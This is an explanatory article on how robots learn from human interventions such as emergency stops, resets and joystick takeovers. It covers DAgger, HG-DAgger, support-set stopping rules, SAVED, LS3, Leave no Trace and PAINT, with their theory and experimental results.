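# Learning from human interventions in robot training: how resets and corrections define safe and high-value states

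## How people step in while a robot learns

Learning from interventions is a way of training robots in which a person watches the robot act on its own and interrupts it when it does something wrong. The robot then adjusts its behaviour in response. An intervention is any act that interrupts the robot's own control. Researchers have tried this on model race cars, a full-size car, simulated drones and robot arms. The method is appealing mostly because it takes less human effort than the usual alternatives, which require somebody either to express in numbers what counts as doing the task well or to demonstrate the task often enough to cover every situation the robot might meet. People who supervise robots already intervene as part of their work. Researchers disagree about what a robot may conclude from an intervention, or from a long stretch without one.

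Suppose a wheeled robot has to learn to cross a cluttered room and leave by the door on the far side. It starts on a mark near one wall. A table with chairs stands in the middle, a second doorway opens into a kitchen, and a recess behind the sofa ends in a wall. A person stands by with a red button and a joystick. *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) uses a similar room as its example, with a supervisor who may press the button when the robot hits things or wanders into rooms unrelated to the task.

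Pressing the emergency stop (e-stop) button ends the attempt. Ainsworth and colleagues model this as an end to the episode with no further reward, which is the heaviest penalty possible when rewards run from 0 to 1. They argue that a button is more natural for human operators than rating states or naming the right action, and perhaps gives a less noisy signal. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, point out that a stop rules out continuing but doesn't specify what the robot should do instead. If the person stops the robot with its bumper against a chair, the stop doesn't show whether the robot should have gone left or right, or how many moves earlier it went wrong.

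After a stop, someone usually resets the robot by carrying it back to its mark and straightening the chairs. The person also resets it after it has reached the door or run out of time, so a reset alone doesn't show whether the attempt succeeded. A reset is informative when the robot could not have managed without it. Ainsworth and colleagues mention earlier work in which a robot learns a separate "soft reset" behaviour for driving itself back, and needs an ordinary "hard" reset only when that fails. In such a system, a hard reset is evidence that the robot had got somewhere it could not leave.

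The joystick allows a takeover, in which the person takes control, drives for a while and hands control back without ending the attempt. In the simulated drone landings of *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2018), the person did this by holding down a trigger. The person's actions during a takeover are the correction. A correction looks like a short demonstration, but Goecks and colleagues reserve "demonstration" for control that lasts the whole episode and use "intervention" for control that covers only the part where the person thinks the robot needs it.

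Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, model a person's takeover with two separate functions, one for when to step in and one for how. The split is useful because the timing is evidence about what the robot has just been doing, while the correction is evidence about what it should do next. Neither shows why the person stepped in. Someone who steers the robot away from the table may have feared a collision or may just have found the robot slow. Teegavarapu and colleagues also found that real users' corrections were often suboptimal, so a correction doesn't necessarily show the best way to recover.

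### The vocabulary of robot learning

A state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. For a robot driving around a room, this means its position, heading and speed, and where the furniture is. An action is a command, such as a pair of wheel speeds. The policy, written π, is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state, and is usually a neural network. Many robots already have a policy, called the prior policy, before anybody intervenes. It is often trained on demonstrations.

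A reward is a number that the robot receives after each step, say 1 on reaching the door and 0 otherwise. The value of a state is the future reward that the robot can expect from there under its policy:

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s ]

The discount γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a door that the robot is sure to reach in 50 steps is worth 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, and one it is sure to reach in 200 steps is worth about 0.13. The Q-value, Q^π(s, a), is the same expectation for a robot that first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. A robot can use values to compare places in the room, but to improve it also needs Q-values, which let it compare actions in the same place, such as turning left or right.

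The robot estimates Q-values with a learned function called a critic. Training usually moves Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where s′ is the state that followed and a′ is the action the policy would choose there. The critic learns from transitions stored in a replay buffer, each recording a state, an action, a reward and the next state. An off-policy learner can train on transitions that its current policy did not produce, so it can use those recorded while a person controls the robot as well as the robot's own.

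One more quantity comes up constantly in the mathematics of interventions. The state-action visitation of a policy measures how often it passes through each pair of state and action. Pronovost and colleagues define it as

d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a | π)

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to one. With γ = 0.9, the first step of an attempt has a weight of 0.1, the second 0.09, and so on. If a robot stays on its mark forever, all the weight falls on one state-action pair, being at the mark and standing still. A policy's expected reward depends on the policy only through this distribution, so two policies with the same visitation distribution are equally good whatever the rewards are.

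### Why copying demonstrations fails

Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to use a person's skill, involves no interventions. The person drives the robot to the door many times, and supervised learning fits a policy to the recorded state-action pairs. Its weakness is that the robot's own actions can take it to states missing from the recordings, which cover only states the person reached.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard account of how a cloned policy's errors compound. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and a task takes T steps. If errors stayed isolated, the robot would make about Tε of them. But one error may put the robot in a state no demonstration covered, where it may keep erring for all the remaining steps, up to T. The first error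 can happen at any of the T steps, with probability at most about ε at each, so the expected total can reach T²ε. For a crossing of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected number of errors is 0.1 if they stay isolated and as many as 10 if they compound. The bound is a worst case, though some problems attain it.

Their experiments in two video games show this mechanism. In a kart-racing game, a human expert steered around a track that the kart could fall off. The cloned policy did not improve as the expert drove more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a good distance. The cloned player often got stuck against an obstacle, a position the expert was never in. Our robot would get stuck against a chair leg in the same way if the person had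 always steered well clear of the chairs.

Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift, or covariate shift (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). How fast the errors accumulate depends on the setting. The quadratic figure applies to problems with discrete states and actions. For continuous control, where a steering angle can take any value, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites evidence that errors can grow exponentially and that changing the learning procedure alone will not prevent this. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) reviews work by other theorists who found settings where the guarantee does not worsen as the task gets longer. Cloning therefore does not always fail this way, but more demonstrations of the same kind may not reduce the risk.

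### DAgger and HG-DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed to collect the expert's answers in the states where the robot actually ends up. Their algorithm is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, and it runs in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner fits a first policy to the recording.
2. The learner runs its current policy. In early rounds the expert's choice may replace the learner's at random, with a probability β that shrinks from round to round.
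3. The expert labels every state visited during the run with the action he or she would have taken there.
4. The learner adds these labels to all the earlier ones, fits a new policy to the whole collection, and returns to step 2.

After 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track in the kart game. DAgger's guarantee replaces the T²ε for cloning with uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the error rate that some available policy can achieve in the states the learner visits. Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert acts from then on. If the expert can undo a slip in a few steps, as with a nudge against a chair, u is small and mistakes add up only in proportion to T. If the expert cannot undo it, as with a fall down a staircase, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is then no better than the one for cloning.

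The expert in *Super Mario Bros.* was a program, which can label thousands of states without tiring. The rule is awkward for a person. With β at zero, the person keeps indicating what they would do while the robot does something else, so they never feel the effect of their choices. With β above zero, control switches back and forth between person and robot. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that people experience this as lag in the controls and overcorrect, which spoils the labels. The rule also leaves a half-trained policy wholly or partly in charge of a real machine. Goecks and colleagues report that when researchers used DAgger to teach a drone to avoid obstacles, the person labelled each flight afterwards from a slowed-down video.

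HG-DAgger, for human-gated DAgger, lets the person decide who drives. The robot acts until the person judges that it has entered an unsafe region. The person then takes over, brings it back to a safe one with nobody else touching the controls, and returns control. Kelly and colleagues write P for the states that the person judges safe, the permitted set, and g for a switch that equals 1 outside P and 0 inside it. The combined system follows

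π(x) = g(x) π_H(x) + (1 − g(x)) π_N(o)

where π_H is the human, π_N is the novice policy, x is the full state and o is the part of it that the robot's sensors deliver. Only pairs recorded while g = 1 join the training data, on top of an initial set of demonstrations. The robot therefore imitates corrections and learns nothing from the time it spends driving acceptably. (The method also learns a threshold on the policy's own uncertainty, as a measure of risk.)

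Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. All the policies began from 10,000 labelled actions and then received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. Over the first 5,000 samples of the road test, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times, DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger did neither. The researchers caution that the road data are too limited for statistical confidence, but HG-DAgger's advantage also appeared in simulation. The method needs a person who can spot danger and react quickly.

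Discarding the uneventful driving can make the learned steering abrupt. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues used HG-DAgger to train a model car to take a sharp corner. It learned to do so without collisions from only 223 samples of human control, but it weaved, scoring 0.0217 for abrupt steering against the human driver's 0.0114. The training set consisted largely of recoveries, which are jerky. DAgger and HG-DAgger are now more reference points than the research frontier, though HG-DAgger is still used. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) uses it to test how far compounding errors explain the benefit of executing long sequences of actions without observing the scene again.

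### Four properties of a state

Kelly's permitted set contains the states that a person judges safe. "Safe" can mean several things in this literature, so it helps to distinguish four properties of a state. A state is in the support set if an expert doing the task would pass through it. It is recoverable if the robot can get from it back to a starting state without human help. It is tolerated if the person is content not to intervene, though this depends on what the robot does there as well as on the state itself. It is high-value if the robot is likely to complete the task from there.

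Suppose the robot is standing still in the recess behind the sofa, facing the wall. No expert on the way to the door would go there. The robot can reverse out and return to its mark, so the state is recoverable. Nothing is about to break, so the person may well leave it alone, at least for a time, though Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to step in once progress stalls. But if the current policy has learned only to press forward, the robot will rarely reach the door from here, so the state has low value.

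A person may also tolerate a state from which the robot can't recover, which is more dangerous than interrupting a recoverable one. Kelly and colleagues note that a vehicle may be in free space but already bound to collide. If a robot rolls too fast towards the table, a collision can become unavoidable while there is still clear floor ahead, and a person across the room may not reach for the joystick until braking no longer helps.

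The person does nothing both when the robot is in the recess and when it is on the last clear stretch of floor before the table. A learner that takes inaction for approval will accept both places. A learner that ends every attempt at the edge of the expert's usual paths will stop the robot in the recess, even though it could have reversed out.

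## Support sets: the states an expert would visit

A person holding an emergency stop button has to decide when a robot has strayed too far for the attempt to be worth continuing. Ainsworth and colleagues propose stopping the robot as soon as it leaves the expert's support set. In the cluttered room, this set contains the floor along the expert's usual route around the table, but not the kitchen, the recess behind the sofa or any position with the bumper against a chair.

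Programmers have long used cruder versions of this rule. In the classic pole-balancing exercise, an attempt ends when the pole tips past a fixed angle, and many standard simulated tasks have similar hard-coded limits. Ainsworth and colleagues instead take the limits from an expert's behaviour and work out how much a learner can lose by never exploring beyond them.

### How stops change the task

Suppose an attempt lasts at most H steps and each step brings a reward between 0 and 1. Write J(π) for the total reward that policy π can expect from one attempt, S for the set of all states and Ŝ for the support set. Inside Ŝ the task stays as it was. The step that takes the robot outside ends the attempt and itself earns nothing:

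P̂(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if s′ is in Ŝ

P̂(end | s, a) = the total probability of all s′ outside Ŝ

R̂(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) if s′ is in Ŝ, and 0 otherwise

Here P is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, R is the reward for that step, and the hats mark the altered task. If a robot driving past the kitchen doorway has a 5% chance of slipping through it, the same action in the altered task has a 5% chance of ending the attempt, so the learner never experiences the kitchen. The altered task is an ordinary task with fewer states, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can train on it without modification.

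A smaller set takes less time to explore, but the removed states may include useful ones. Ainsworth and colleagues separate these two effects using regret, which is the reward a learner misses over T steps of training compared with a good policy that was running all along. Let π\* be the best policy for the original task and π̂\* the best policy for the altered one. Then

Regret(T) ≤ ⌈T/H⌉ · [J(π\*) − J(π̂\*)] + [reward of π̂\* − reward of the learner, over T steps of the altered task]

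The first part is reward that the learner loses in every attempt, even when it has nothing more to learn, so it is multiplied by the number of attempts, T/H rounded up. The second part is the reward lost while learning, and it depends on the size of Ŝ rather than of S. Ainsworth and colleagues cite one bound for it, √(H|S||A|T) + H²|S|²|A|, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Halving the number of states divides the first term by about 1.4 and the second by 4.

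Suppose that removing half the states lowers reward by 0.01 units per attempt but saves 200 units while the robot learns. The robot with the smaller set is then ahead in total reward until its 20,000th attempt. For longer training, the robot can start inside the set and continue in the full task, since a policy learned in one also runs in the other. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest both this and widening the set gradually, but they tested neither in their experiments.

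### How much the removed states can cost

The theorems bound the lasting loss relative to the expert's policy π_e, which may be far from optimal. The hitting probability h(s) is the chance that the expert visits state s at least once in an attempt.

Theorem 4.1 covers a support set that contains every state with h(s) above zero. In that case J(π̂\*) ≥ J(π_e), so the best policy in the altered task does at least as well as the expert. The expert never leaves the set, so it earns the same in both tasks, and the best policy in the altered task earns at least that much there. Moving a policy from the altered task back to the original can't lower its reward, because a stop only ever replaces rewards of zero or more with zero. (The theorem assumes that the learner is able to represent the expert's policy.)

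Theorem 4.2 covers sets that omit some states the expert does use, either because the supervisor stopped the robot by mistake or because someone wanted a smaller set:

J(π_e) − J(π̂\*) ≤ H · Σ h(s), summed over all s outside Ŝ

The expert loses reward only in attempts that touch a removed state. Such an attempt loses at most H units, one per step, and the chance of touching any removed state is at most the sum of the chances of touching each one. If attempts last 50 steps and these chances add up to 0.02, the expert loses on average at most 50 × 0.02 = 1 unit of reward per attempt, out of a possible 50.

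The sum can badly overstate the risk. Suppose the expert goes round the far side of the table once in 50 attempts and crosses ten patches of floor it never otherwise uses. Each patch has a hitting probability of 0.02, so they add up to 0.2 and the bound is 10 units. But the expert crosses all ten in the same one attempt in 50, so the true loss can't be more than 1 unit. Ainsworth and colleagues add that a sensible expert's unusual attempts tend to be its poor ones, so an attempt that leaves the set probably had much less than H to lose.

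When positions and speeds vary continuously, the chance of hitting any exact state is typically zero, so h(s) is useless. A corollary instead bounds the loss by ρH², where ρ is the average fraction of time the expert spends outside Ŝ. For 50-step attempts (H = 50), the bound is again 1 unit if the expert spends 0.04% of its time outside Ŝ.

### Estimating the set from recorded runs

Nobody knows h(s) in advance, so Ainsworth and colleagues record n expert runs and estimate it as ĥ(s), the fraction of runs that pass through s. They then remove states, starting with the least visited, as long as the removed states' ĥ values add up to no more than an allowance ξ. With ten runs, a state that appears in only one has an ĥ of 0.1, so an allowance below 0.1 removes only states that never appeared. The recordings don't need to include the expert's actions, so videos may be enough.

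Theorem 5.1 adds the estimation error ε to the bound:

J(π_e) − J(π̂\*) ≤ (ξ + ε)H with probability at least 1 − |S| · exp(−2ε²n/|S|²)

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true one. If every ĥ(s) is at most ε/|S| too low, the errors on the removed states add up to at most ε, so Theorem 4.2 applies with ξ + ε in place of ξ.

Taken literally, this requires an enormous number of runs. For a 5% chance of failure, solving for n gives

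n = |S|² · ln(|S|/0.05) / (2ε²)

For a grid of 64 states and ε = 0.1, this is 4,096 × 7.15 / 0.02, or about 1.5 million runs. Even with that many runs, ε alone allows a loss of 5 units if attempts last 50 steps. Yet in an experiment on a small grid, Ainsworth and colleagues got very good support sets from as few as ten runs.

Much of the gap comes from the way the proof works. It requires all 64 frequencies to be accurate to within 0.0016 at once, in case the errors on the removed states all point the same way. Hoeffding's inequality also doesn't account for how rare the removed states are, although the observed frequency of a rare event fluctuates far less than that of an event that happens half the time. The bound counts H units of reward for each run that leaves the set, whereas a run in the grid experiment could earn at most 1. Finally, the learner in the experiment only needed a set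 containing one good route, which a handful of runs will usually reveal, rather than every state the expert uses.

Checking a set that has already been chosen takes much less data. The proof of Theorem 4.2 shows that the loss is at most H times the probability that an expert's run leaves the set, so only that probability needs to be estimated. By the same inequality, about 150 fresh runs are enough to be 95% confident that the true probability is no more than 0.1 above the observed one, however many states there are.

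### Experiments without a person at the button

The grid was a version of FrozenLake, a standard test problem in which a character crosses ice from one corner to the opposite one while avoiding holes. The ice is slippery, so a move to the left takes the character left, up or down with equal probability. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, with a discount of 0.99. A hole normally ends the attempt, but Ainsworth and colleagues let the character climb out with a probability of 0.01 per step because they wanted low-value places that don't end the attempt by themselves. A learner that falls in wastes about 100 steps on average, so stops are more useful than in the usual game.

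Ainsworth and colleagues used the optimal policy as the expert. They replaced more and more of its least visited states with stops and solved each version by value iteration, a planning method that updates the value of every state in repeated sweeps. As the set of remaining states shrank, the computation got shorter. The loss of reward was small at first but became severe once they replaced some states crucial for reaching the goal. They then replaced the less visited half of the states and trained two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning and an actor-critic method, with about a hundred random seeds each. Both learned much faster than in the full task and ended only slightly below the optimum.

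Ainsworth and colleagues created worse experts by adding noise to the optimal policy's Q-values, and the best policies within the resulting support sets still did well. This is probably because a worse expert visits a wider range of states, so its set includes a good route even though the expert seldom follows that route from start to finish.

For two continuous tasks, they used a simpler support set. They trained several policies without stops, recorded the best one, and noted the lowest and highest value each state variable took. An attempt ended when any variable left its range. They then trained DDPG, a reinforcement learning algorithm, with and without these limits, using 48 random seeds.

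In one task the algorithm had to balance an inverted pendulum. Without stops, it first spun the pendulum as fast as it could and learned to balance it only later. With stops, it soon learned to keep the speed down, and it converged faster and more reliably. The other task, HalfCheetah, rewards a simulated two-dimensional animal for running fast. Many policies trained without stops flipped the animal over and scooted along. The limits ruled out those positions, and the policies trained with them learned sooner and ended up clearly better.

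These experiments show that a good set is valuable, but obtaining one required a well-trained policy. Ainsworth and colleagues computed the stops from trained policies instead of having a person press a button, so a stop never came late and the same state always had the same outcome. The NeurIPS meta-review called the paper's theory compelling but its experiments "rather minimalistic", and described the method's restriction to discrete problems as a serious limitation. Setting limits on each variable separately only partly addresses this restriction. In our room, the expert's path curves round the table, so the smallest rectangle that contains the path also contains the table.

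### Standing still, shortcuts and negative rewards

A robot that stays on its starting mark never leaves the support set, because every expert run begins there. If reaching the door gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0, waiting gives the same reward as being stopped, so the learner has no reason to prefer either. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest using a separate set for each time step. The set for step t contains the states that the expert has more than a small probability ε of occupying at that step. The mark is in the set for step 0 but not in the set for step 5, so the robot must leave it by step 5 to stay within the support sets.

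Keeping a separate set for each time step takes up to H times as much memory. It also requires more recorded runs, since each run supplies only one state for each set. A delay can also end an attempt. If the robot spends ten steps getting free of a chair and then rejoins the expert's path, the attempt ends because the expert visited that state at an earlier step and it is not in the current step's set.

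A compromise is to count visits. Let f(s) be the number of time steps whose set includes s. The attempt ends once the robot has been in s more than f(s) times, so a late robot can still pass through. Theorem 4.1 still holds, because the expert never visits s more than f(s) times. However, f(s) combines time steps from different runs. If the expert reaches the corner of the table at step 10 in some runs, at step 20 in others and at every step between in the rest, then f(s) is 11 there, and a robot could idle at the corner for 11 steps even though the expert never spent more than one. The state must also include the robot's visit counts, because they affect when the attempt ends, and this gives the learner more to learn. Ainsworth and colleagues did not test either variant.

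Visit counts don't solve the problem of shortcuts. Suppose the expert takes 100 steps to go round the table, while a gap between the table and the sofa would get the robot to the door in 60. With a discount of 0.99, reaching the door is worth about 0.37 by the expert's route and 0.55 through the gap. The expert never uses the gap, so the support set excludes it even if it is safe, whereas a person watching the robot might have let it through. Staying inside the set causes no loss relative to the expert, as Theorem 4.1 guarantees. But it causes a loss of 0.18 relative to the best policy in every attempt, and more training inside the set won't reduce that loss.

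The method also depends on rewards never being negative. Suppose the robot instead loses 1 for every step it takes to reach the door. From 40 steps away, it loses 40 by driving to the door but only 1 by bumping into the nearest chair, which ends the attempt after a single step. A learner would quickly learn to head for the chair.

Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LS3*, use this kind of reward, −1 for each step outside the goal, and avoid the problem by not ending the attempt. When a robot breaks a constraint, such as avoiding an obstacle, they freeze it in place until the time runs out, so it keeps losing 1 per step. If 1 is added to every reward, a frozen robot earns 0 for the rest of the attempt and a robot at the goal earns 1 per step, so freezing is equivalent to the stop in Ainsworth and colleagues' method. The alternative is a one-off penalty, which has to be at least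 as large as what the robot would lose by carrying on. Wilcox and colleagues tried adding such penalties to one of the algorithms they compared against. Larger penalties made the algorithm worse at the task without making it much better at respecting constraints, and the researchers suspect that freezing was already enough of a deterrent.

### Planning back to states that led to success

A robot that plans ahead can safely leave the known states if it has a way back. *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2019) keeps a set of every state from attempts that reached the goal. The set starts with demonstrations and grows as the robot succeeds on its own. A new state counts as inside the set if it lies within a distance α of a stored one, which is a very simple density model.

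At each step, the robot does the following:

1. It draws many candidate sequences of actions, 10 or 15 steps long in most of the tasks.
2. It simulates each sequence several times, using a model of its own motion that it has learned from data.
3. It discards a sequence if any of the simulations ends outside the set, or if too many of them break a constraint that the user has specified, such as staying clear of an obstacle.
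4. From the remaining sequences it looks for the one with the lowest expected cost, including a learned estimate of the cost still to come after the last step. It carries out the first action and plans again.

Thananjeyan and colleagues call this a safe set, but a state is included because the robot or its demonstrator has completed the task from there. Membership is therefore evidence of high value, and a separate constraint handles obstacles. As the policy changes, the robot may lose the ability to finish from states it passed through long ago, so the method can drop old states from the set.

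Only the end of a plan has to lie in the set, so the robot can try some of the shortcuts that a support set forbids. With ten-step plans, it could cross a 15-step gap, since it would never be more than eight steps from known floor, but it could not reach the middle of a 30-step gap. A similar limit appeared in one of the simulated navigation tasks, where a large obstacle had a narrow channel through it. SAVED did better than the other algorithms that learned only from whether they had reached the goal, but a planner that had no such set and minimized straight-line distance to the goal found a better route.

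The distance α needs tuning. When Thananjeyan and colleagues set it too low, the robot could hardly explore and did poorly at the task. When they set it too high, the robot entered unsafe regions and learning was unstable at first. The support set made learning much steadier in a simulated pick-and-place task but gave no improvement in a simple reaching task. In both tasks, the model-free algorithms, which learn without planning, eventually outperformed SAVED when given 10,000 attempts. This resembles the trade-off between quick learning and a lasting loss in performance, although the planner itself may account for part of the difference.

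In the most impressive result, one arm of a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot learned to wrap thread around the other arm to tie a knot, starting from 100 hand-coded demonstrations with some added noise. The arm had to stay within a 1 cm tube around the demonstrated path. During the first 50 attempts, which took about an hour, it succeeded more than 75% of the time, while the two other learning algorithms mostly failed. After training, it tied the knot in all 20 trials and took 21.9 steps on average, compared with about 34 for the demonstrations.

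A set of states doesn't record the order in which the robot should visit them, and this caused a failure in another task on the same robot. The arm had to trace a figure of eight, whose path crosses itself in the middle. At the crossing, SAVED took a shortcut to the goal through states that all belonged to successful runs, and skipped part of the figure. Thananjeyan and colleagues avoided the problem by cutting the figure into segments that don't cross themselves and training on each one separately. The same omission lets the robot wait on its mark, and the time-dependent sets would address both cases.

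### Recognising promising states in camera images

Comparing states by distance worked for SAVED because its tasks had fewer than 17 state variables. A camera image has thousands of pixels, and two images can differ in most of them while showing nearly the same scene. Searching the stored examples also takes longer as more are added. Wilcox and colleagues developed Latent Space Safe Sets (LS3) to solve both problems. One neural network compresses each image to 32 numbers, called the latent state. A second network uses them to estimate the probability that the state belongs to the set. The robot then plans in the latent space much as it does in SAVED.

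The second network is a classifier and not a density model, so it learns from failures as well as successes. That creates a difficulty. An attempt may go well for 90 steps and fail in the last ten, and a simple classifier would then treat the first 90 states as bad examples. Wilcox and colleagues therefore train the classifier f towards the target

max( 1 if sₜ was on a successful attempt and 0 otherwise, γ_S · f(sₜ₊₁) )

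A state from a failed attempt gets partial credit if the next state has a high score. With γ_S = 0.9, a state one step before a state that is certain to be in the set scores 0.9, two steps before it 0.81, and three steps before it 0.73. At a threshold of 0.8, the first two would count as inside. This recursion made little difference in a simple navigation task, but leaving it out made performance significantly worse in a task where an arm had to push three blocks one after another.

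If no candidate plan ends in the set, the robot multiplies the threshold by 0.8 and searches again, so the set steers exploration but never ends an attempt. Setting the threshold too low gave the robot too little guidance to complete the pushing task after its initial training on recorded data. Setting it too high also hurt performance, because the planner then exploited errors in the classifier. Plans of three steps worked best. One-step plans kept the robot so close to earlier successes that it couldn't improve much, and very long plans took it too far from them for its predictions to be reliable.

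Wilcox and colleagues compared LS3 with a version without the set and with soft actor-critic, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They started soft actor-critic from the same kind of demonstrations. Each table cell gives the percentage of training attempts that completed the task, then the percentage that broke a constraint, both averaged over ten random seeds.

| Simulated task | LS3 | LS3 without the set | Soft actor-critic |
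|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 98.8 / 0.5 | 81.8 / 1.9 | 0.0 / 0.6 |
| Reaching | 87.0 / 10.2 | 73.6 / 24.7 | 50.2 / 14.6 |
| Pushing three blocks | 64.8 / 10.7 | 36.6 / 12.2 | 42.5 / 3.3 |

The set raised the success rate in all three tasks, but its effect on safety is less clear. Violations fell by more than half in navigation and reaching, while in the pushing task the difference between 10.7% and 12.2% is well within the statistical error. Soft actor-critic had the fewest violations in pushing, and Wilcox and colleagues think this is because it made so little progress that it seldom got near the states where blocks fall off the table. A low violation rate may therefore mean only that the robot made little progress on the task.

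LS3 also controlled the da Vinci robot in a task that required guiding a cable past an obstacle using camera images. With three random seeds, LS3 soon outperformed the demonstrations, while the two comparison algorithms failed to learn the task. As in the SAVED experiments, the robot always began from nearly the same position and had one fixed goal. If someone rearranged the furniture in our room, the stored successes would be evidence only about the old layout.

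## Recoverable states: when a reset is needed

A support set shows which states an expert visits, but not whether a robot could get back to them from elsewhere. A learning robot makes thousands of attempts, and each time it gets stuck, training stops until a person resets it. Researchers who want robots to practise with little supervision therefore count a state as safe if it is recoverable.

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) defines recoverability with a function R(s). R(s) is 1 if some policy has a non-zero probability of getting the robot from state s back to a starting state, and 0 otherwise. The function depends on what the robot is physically capable of, not on what it has learned so far.

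The set of recoverable states and the support set can each contain states that the other lacks. The recess behind the sofa has R = 1, although no expert goes there. Suppose the door out of the room locks behind the robot. Every successful expert run goes through that door, so the hallway beyond is in the support set, but the robot can't get back to its mark from there. An expert who glues two parts together also makes an irreversible change on purpose.

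A non-zero probability of return is a weak requirement. Even the holes in Ainsworth and colleagues' version of FrozenLake count as recoverable under it, although climbing out usually takes a long time. A practical method must specify how likely or how quick the return has to be.

### Learning the way back

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, train two policies at once. The forward policy earns the ordinary task reward. The reset policy earns reward for being close to a starting state, such as standing upright in a running task. The two take turns:

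1. The forward policy proposes an action a in the current state s.
2. Before the robot carries it out, the reset policy's critic estimates Q_reset(s, a), the reset reward to expect if the robot takes this action and then tries to return.
3. If the estimate is below a threshold Q_min, the robot drops the action and the reset policy takes over. This is an early abort. Otherwise the robot carries out the action and continues until its time runs out, when the reset policy takes over anyway.
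4. If the robot fails to get back in N consecutive tries, a person performs a hard reset.

If the reset reward is 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, Q_reset is the probability of getting back. With Q_min at 0.4, our robot would not roll towards the top of a staircase if it estimated its chance of returning at 30%. The method thus confines exploration to the set

E\* = { (s, a) : Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min }

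This set depends on the current reset policy as much as on the room. Early in training it may exclude the recess because the robot has not yet learned to reverse, and it grows as the reset policy improves. The rule for hard resets has the same ambiguity, because a robot in an irrecoverable state will fail N times in a row, but it may also do so in a recoverable state if its reset policy is still poor.

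Eysenbach and colleagues compared this method, only in simulation, with ordinary training, which uses a hard reset after every attempt. In one task, an arm pushed a puck to a target and could knock it out of reach. The new method learned somewhat more slowly but reached the same reward with half as many hard resets. In another, a simulated cheetah ran on a cliff and could jump off. The new method needed about a tenth as many hard resets and ended with a substantially higher reward.

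The researchers attribute the higher reward to time saved, because a cheetah that had jumped stayed at the bottom until the next reset and learned nothing useful there. A person with an e-stop would also have saved some of that time, so the reward advantage might be smaller against a baseline with human supervision.

Hard resets become even rarer when the robot is allowed more tries at returning. In the puck task, allowing one try avoided 64% of the hard resets, and allowing four reduced the remainder by a factor of 2.5 while lowering the reward by less than 25%. A robot that is really stuck learns nothing during the extra tries. In the cliff task, more tries brought hard resets close to zero without lowering the reward.

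Making the robot more cautious by raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% in a small grid, without lengthening the time to solve the task. But estimates of Q_reset are unreliable in states the robot has never visited, so Eysenbach and colleagues trained an ensemble of critics, usually 20, from different random starting weights. With only one critic, the arm failed to learn the puck task and still needed many hard resets. In the grid, a high threshold stopped the robot from exploring if one critic's estimate below it was enough to trigger an abort, but not if all the estimates had to be below it. In the continuous tasks, this choice made little difference.

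Resets can give a robot practice even when it doesn't need rescuing. Eysenbach and colleagues studied a task in which a robot had to swing a ball into a cup. Every state was recoverable, so the robot could in principle have practised forever without help. But when one robot ran its forward policy continuously, it kept the ball in the cup after catching it, collected the maximum reward, and never learned to catch a ball hanging below the cup. A robot with a reset policy took the ball out after each success and learned the task without a single hard reset. A person who returns a robot to its starting position may be giving it the same kind of practice.

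Early aborts can arrange this practice in order of difficulty. In a peg-insertion task, the researchers trained the reset policy to insert the peg and the forward policy to remove it, starting with the peg in the hole. At first, the forward policy was aborted as soon as the peg was slightly out, so the reset policy only had to move it a short distance. As the reset policy improved, the aborts came later and it had to insert the peg from further away. A robot that practised only insertion, always from outside the hole, never solved the task.

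Requiring the robot to be able to return becomes a limitation when success is irreversible. In another grid with two equally rewarding goals, the aborts kept the robot away from the one it could not leave. This was harmless because the other goal was available. If the robot could not leave any of the goals, the same rule would prevent it from finishing. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore assume that some policy can return from at least one of the most rewarding states.

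They also acknowledge that the robot can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a hard reset. Their method counts all hard resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. A real robot would also have to work out from noisy sensors whether the room was back as it was.

### When the robot should ask for help

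Xie and colleagues try to separate states that the robot can't leave from states it has not yet learned to leave. Their method, PAINT, trains a classifier R̂(s) to estimate R(s) from a person's answers about individual states. When R̂ falls below 0.5, the robot takes random actions for several hundred steps to collect more examples of irrecoverable states, then requests a reset. Nobody has to watch it until then. The random actions helped in a simulated maze, but a real robot might damage itself by moving randomly after it gets stuck.

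The person who performs the reset also labels each state the robot has visited since the previous reset as recoverable or not. They only have to find the last recoverable state, because every state before it is recoverable too. From any of those earlier states, the robot could continue to the last recoverable one and return from there.

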